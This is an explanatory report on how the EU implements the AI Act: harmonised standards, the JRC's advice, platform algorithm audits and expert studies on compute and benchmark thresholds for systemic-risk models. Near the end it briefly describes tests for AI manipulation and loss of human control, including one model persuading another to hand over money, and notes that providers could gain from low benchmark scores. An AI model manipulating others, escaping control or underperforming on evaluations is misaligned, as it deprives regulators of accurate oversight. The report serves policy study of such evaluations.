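A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that the Commission requests from a European standards body to support a law. Once the Commission has assessed the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that they meet the requirements.

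For the AI Act, the work falls to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission's request of May 2023 covered ten subjects:

- risk management
- data governance and quality
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
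- conformity assessment

Experts from industry, universities, public bodies and civil society draft the standards and seek consensus. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but do not write the standards.

In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (2023), Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the requirements in the draft Act. They found that existing and planned international standards covered part of the requirements, and that the committee planned European standards for many of the gaps. They also suggested additions to the scope of those future standards.

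In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the JRC and the Commission's digital department reviewed all the draft standards, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. They used a checklist to assess, for instance, whether requirements were clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. The main problems were the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

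### Why international standards fell short

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, had already published standards on AI, but JRC researchers judged them insufficient for the AI Act, mainly because they are meant to protect different things from the Act. Adopting them would have saved time and spared companies a second set of rules.

In international management standards, a risk is generally something that might stop an organisation from achieving its objectives, while the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, if a company's recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants, but few of them notice and none sue, the risk to the company may be small. The company could reasonably give the problem low priority, even though the harm to the applicants is the same whether or not they notice or sue.

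The international standards also tend to address how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates a product from its first design to its use after sale. A company can have good committees and careful records and still sell an inaccurate system. Some of the existing documents offer only guidance, which cannot support a presumption of conformity because it sets no definite requirements. The standards also did not cover many modern techniques, including generative AI.

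The best-known case is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission assessed it against the Act's requirement for a quality management system and found it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the overall objective. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had similarly declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context.

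The JRC's brief still suggested using parts of the international work. It proposed borrowing individual clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, building on a planned international taxonomy of AI transparency, and using established information-security controls. The drafts appear to have moved in the direction the JRC wanted. By February 2026 the draft on risk management covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The JRC does not deserve all the credit, since the Commission's request and the Act itself called for the same thing.

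### Late standards and later deadlines

The JRC's judgement left the committee with more to write from scratch. In 2024 the JRC brief already described slow progress and difficulty agreeing even on the scope of new standards. It called for the standards to be published well before August 2026, when most high-risk rules were due to apply.

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The EU responded by postponing the rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in late June of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. The new dates appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

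| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

At the start of December 2026, the main requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. CEN and CENELEC published the first of the requested standards, on quality management, in October, when the others were still in development. A standard creates the presumption of conformity only after a reference to it appears in the Official Journal. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and points their providers to a code of practice instead.

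The delay spares companies from meeting requirements before anyone has agreed how to test for them. But people whom recruitment software rejects in early 2027 will lack the protection they would have had under the original timetable. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act is too demanding for high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they only gave the EU more time.

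### Should standards bodies decide questions of rights?

As the Catalan study shows, someone has to decide whether a more accurate model is acceptable if it wrongly labels foreigners high-risk twice as often, and no measurement can settle that. The JRC has advised that standards should set criteria and test procedures without fixing a threshold for every system. This avoids a single crude number but leaves much of the judgement to the provider.

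The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that the Act in effect hands political decisions to bodies that are supposed to have a purely technical role. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, questioned how far standards can protect fundamental rights but accepted that they can encourage good practice. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to who takes part. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) described the committees as heavily skewed towards the technology industry, and its researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policymaking to a private body was "deeply problematic".

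The Commission replied that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. But it said it held no official statistics, and the committee's membership list gives no professional affiliations, so outsiders can't easily check either side's claim. A head count wouldn't settle the dispute anyway, since a large company can pay staff to attend meetings for years. The EU does fund groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The trade union confederation ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

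Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In the decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission carries out a meaningful review of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The JRC's expertise counts most in that review, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that protects people too weakly. Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally after publication.

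### Inspecting the algorithms of large platforms

Much of the work on standards concerns products before they go on sale, but the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) examines algorithms that millions of people already use. The JRC opened ECAT in Seville in April 2023, and it helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must also take steps to reduce those risks and undergo independent audits.

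ECAT's specialists analyse the companies' risk assessments and audit reports and run technical tests on systems such as the recommender algorithms that choose which video or post comes next. Outside testing matters because companies have an interest in describing their own algorithms favourably. The Commission can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works, and can inspect a company's premises. ECAT provides the technical skills to use these powers, but it cannot fine a platform or order it to change.

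TikTok Lite was an early case involving the kind of design question that ECAT studies. In spring 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain with a scheme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings in April because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed beforehand whether the scheme could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the scheme within days. It also promised to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August. The Commission ran the case and took the decision, so the outcome doesn't show how much ECAT contributed.

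## How has it helped the AI Office identify the most capable models?

The AI Office has to decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class, but the AI Act does not specify how to measure the high-impact capabilities that qualify them for it. After EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, JRC researchers and two outside experts wrote an internal report on the technical questions this raised. One of their main conclusions was that more research was needed.

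The JRC then set up a pool of 15 outside experts, who worked closely with the AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025. In October 2025, the JRC published their six studies, which cover training compute, capabilities, generality, modified models, safety tests, and reach (how many people use a model). JRC staff edited the studies, but the views are the authors' own, not those of the editors or the Commission.

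### Counting training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to estimate how much computation was used to train a model. The *hardware-based* estimate multiplies the number of chips, the number of operations each chip can perform per second, the length of the training in seconds, and the share of their peak speed the chips achieved. That share is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

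The *parameter-based* estimate starts from the model's design. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct itself. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

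6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first method can check the second. A company running 16,000 chips at 40% of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each would need about 65 days to perform this many operations. If it reported only 20 days of training on those chips, at least one of its figures would have to be wrong, because the chips could not have finished in that time even at full speed.

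Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean. In 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This difference is small compared with the factor of ten between the thresholds under discussion.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. The team would include all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, and computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took several hundred times as much computation as learning from it, so leaving out the games would exclude nearly all of the computation.

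They would exclude abandoned experiments from a model's training compute, along with synthetic data (material generated by another AI model) that other developers could reuse. They acknowledge that the second exclusion is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, because Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model before deployment and count towards its training compute.

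### Should the threshold be higher?

The model in the example is above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below the 10²⁶ that Erben and colleagues recommended. They thought the current threshold would capture more models than the AI Office could examine thoroughly, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of the number captured up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They wanted the threshold to capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

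The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would also soon capture too many models. The team therefore proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year.

Compute is also becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to match existing performance with less training. Some models improve their answers by computing for longer when asked a question, which doesn't add to their training compute. Training methods have changed too. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, and the gain in reasoning ability was far out of proportion to that share. In another experiment, a small model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute.

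With these trends, a dangerous ability may become available at ever smaller scale. Whether the threshold should be lowered in response depends on its purpose. It has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to mark a fixed level of ability, but rise as developers spend more if it is meant to identify the leading models of the day. Erben and colleagues chose the second purpose and relied on the Commission's power to designate smaller models individually. That is reasonable, but the AI Office would have to notice a capable smaller model without using the compute figure.

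### A formula for capabilities

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) tried to measure ability more directly by running 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions with ten possible answers each; GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert over half an hour; MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a mathematics test; and HumanEval, programming tasks.

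A model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others. *Principal component analysis* uses this pattern to combine the scores. It first puts all four tests on a common scale, so that a test with widely spread scores does not dominate. It then finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured 69% of the variation, and the team interpreted it as general capability. With each test score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

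Score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro − 5.25

The regulator would choose a reference model and treat any model that matched or beat its score as having high-impact capabilities. As an example, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. If a new model got 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70 on the four tests, in the order of the formula, its weighted scores would be 1.78, 1.38, 1.64 and 1.82. Subtracting 5.25 from their sum gives 1.37, which would put the new model above the threshold.

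To save money, providers would start with the cheapest test, MMLU-Pro, and could stop if the model scored below 65%. Otherwise, they would run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 next, and could stop if it scored below 40% on the first and below 45% on the second.

The formula's weights make less difference than they appear to, because the four tests contribute almost equally on a common scale, between 23% and 26% each. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that a simple average would give much the same ranking. The choice of reference model has a far larger effect. Nine of the 33 models qualify when the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do when it is o1-preview, an OpenAI model that scored 2.79. The team left this choice to the regulator and noted that by July 2025 a newer model than GPT-4o would be more realistic.

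The formula and the compute threshold can also give different results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, but it scored only 0.52. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 with less than a fifth as many parameters.

The scores are rough. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hard mathematics test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The Llama figure is implausible and may be one of the estimates the team used to fill gaps. The team described the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures. The ranking changed little when they removed any one benchmark, which is encouraging, but the underlying scores could still be wrong.

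### Can a regulator trust benchmarks?

JRC researchers, including Maria Eriksson, Emilia Gómez and David Fernández Llorca, also raised doubts in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which reviewed about 100 studies and appeared in the same year as the capability formula. They found problems with how researchers build tests and how developers use them. Test questions leak into training data, companies have reasons to tune their models to popular tests, and a test may not measure the ability it is named after. Eriksson, Gómez and Fernández Llorca also edited the study that proposed the formula, so the JRC knew of these objections when it published the proposal.

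Regulation adds another problem, because a provider may gain from a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that companies would hesitate to make their products look weak, since customers see the same benchmarks. But a company that can advertise its model with other tests has less reason to hesitate. Hobbhahn and colleagues also proposed that if the regulator got a better result with the same method, that result should count.

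The proposed tests were also becoming less useful before the study came out. The team considered a benchmark exhausted once the three best models were within one percentage point of the highest possible score. They suspected that by May 2025 HumanEval could no longer distinguish the leading models and that MMLU-Pro was close to its limit. A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90 on their formula, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11.

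They proposed updating the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months. They also suggested adding SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, which require a model to carry out longer programming tasks. Regular updates would deal with exhausted tests, but each new set of tests would produce new weights and a new scale. A provider could not compare a spring score with an autumn one, and its model might enter or leave the class without having changed.

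### What makes a model general-purpose?

The AI Office has to know whether a model is a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model before asking whether it poses systemic risk. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed to test this by looking at the model's abilities. Two members of the team, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, had earlier worked on the JRC's readiness charts, which gave each technology its own scale of generality. The new framework was meant to place very different models on one scale.

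The team selected four areas from the 14 cognitive abilities that JRC researchers had used to study jobs: searching for relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They recommended a collection of more than 16,000 test questions that a language model had rated by how much of each ability they demand. A model's level in an area is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The regulator would then average the levels or require a minimum in each area.

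This avoids treating 80% on an easy test as better than 60% on a hard one. Choosing a threshold is again difficult. Burden and colleagues suggested that a level of 4.0 would capture the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But in their table GPT-4o averages 3.90, just below that level, while a model with only 14 billion parameters that learned from DeepSeek-R1 averages 4.13.

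Biological models are a more serious test of the idea. The JRC surveyed 480 of them in August 2026. One of the best known, ESM3 from the American company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins from a partial description of their sequence, structure or function. It can handle many tasks within protein design but cannot summarise a report or solve a logic puzzle. Burden and colleagues would exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, and even if ESM3 passed that step, it would demonstrate little ability in their four areas.

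ESM3 therefore seems to fall outside the rules for GPAI models, including those on systemic risk, regardless of what it might enable someone to make. This follows more from the Act's definition than from the team's method of measurement. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk, but a narrow model can still be dangerous in its own field.

### When does a modified model become a new one?

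Companies constantly adapt existing models, often by *fine-tuning* them (training them further on a smaller set of examples). In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the behaviour of the original and adapted models. Their preferred method adds up the size of the change in each of the same four areas of ability. For example, if a model's levels change from 4.0 in every area to 4.5, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.8, the total difference is 0.7.

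This works for broad changes but could miss a narrow one. A company could teach a model a great deal about dangerous pathogens without changing its general levels much. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question would be more sensitive, if the regulator had chosen questions on the right subject. The team also considered simpler indicators, such as the amount of compute or data used in the modification, but wanted experiments to test whether these predict changes in behaviour. They set no threshold, which they considered a decision for policymakers.

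### What the Commission chose

The Commission published its own answers before the six studies came out, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July. The experts had contributed to the consultation on them. The main differences are as follows:

| Question | The experts' proposal | The Commission's guidelines or the Act |
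|---|---|---|
| Is it a GPAI model? | Test it in four areas of ability | More than 10²³ FLOP, and it generates language, images or video |
| Is a modified model a new one? | Compare its behaviour with the original's | Only if another company uses more than a third of the original's training compute |
| How much compute suggests high-impact capabilities? | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
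| Can benchmarks show high-impact capabilities? | Yes, with a combined score and a reference model | No fixed formula |

On the first two questions, the Commission chose compute over tests of behaviour. A company knows roughly how much compute it used, so it can tell where its model stands without running thousands of test questions. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might be. A Commission spokesperson described the criterion as fairly straightforward and said it gives an indication. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, enough to meet the compute criterion, but it does not meet the second condition because it generates proteins.

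The rule on modified models is very generous to companies that adapt other people's models. To become the provider of a new model based on the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP example, a company would have to use more than a third of that compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the modification alone. That is more than the Act's threshold for an entire model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and that even then the company's duties cover only the modification. But the compute study describes fine-tuning that measurably improved a large model with about one hundred-thousandth of its original training compute. The one-third threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed, though it does spare thousands of small developers from paperwork.

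The rule does not apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the developer does to a model after its main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Pacchiardi and colleagues opened their study with this case, in which a provider develops a new version from an old one, and would have looked at how much the model's behaviour had changed.

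The guidelines could not have adopted the higher systemic-risk threshold, because 10²⁵ is in the Act itself and the Commission would have to amend it by a separate legal act. The Commission is closer to Erben and colleagues on practical matters. It also accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design, and it expects providers to make one before the main training run begins, when Erben and colleagues thought a company would know whether it would pass the threshold.

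### Widely used models and dangerous ones

The other two studies are about systemic risks that a measure of general ability would miss. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses on popular models. If a chatbot slightly favours one side of a political question, the effect on a single user may be negligible, but with millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable. The team thought such harms were less severe than a catastrophe but almost certainly already happening.

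The researchers proposed that providers report each month how many people in the EU use each model, leaving out those who try it only once. Companies with few users would be exempt, and reach might become relevant at millions of users. Surveys would not work, because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them. Counting the customers who connect to a model through software would miss many users, since one customer may run an app with a million users, so the researchers proposed making app operators report too.

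The Act partly supports this. It requires the Commission to consider a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market when at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model. But it also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which makes it awkward to classify an ordinary model on popularity alone. Röttger and colleagues left open whether the Commission could legally demand the monthly reports.

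Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argued for testing what harm a model tends to do as well as how capable it is. He used four categories of risk from the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI providers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. All models would first go through tests that need few resources. More resource-intensive tests would follow for models that did well, showed signs of manipulation or of escaping control, or were meant for sensitive uses such as medicine.

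Vanschoren considered the available tests for cyberattacks fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. One manipulation test has an AI model try to persuade another to hand over money, which is only loosely related to deceiving people. For loss of control, he cited the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, which had been doubling about every seven months. This measures the agents' ability but doesn't show whether they would disobey. He wanted experts to attack the models deliberately, known as *red-teaming*, because fixed tests cannot cover every possible failure.

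This kind of evidence has become more pressing in late 2026, as the Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There is little dispute that their leading models are large enough to meet the compute threshold, so the important questions are how the models behaved and how well the companies contained them. The JRC's documented contribution is to the methods, through the expert pool and its advice to the AI Office. The AI Office conducts the evaluations, and the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to conduct them on its behalf.
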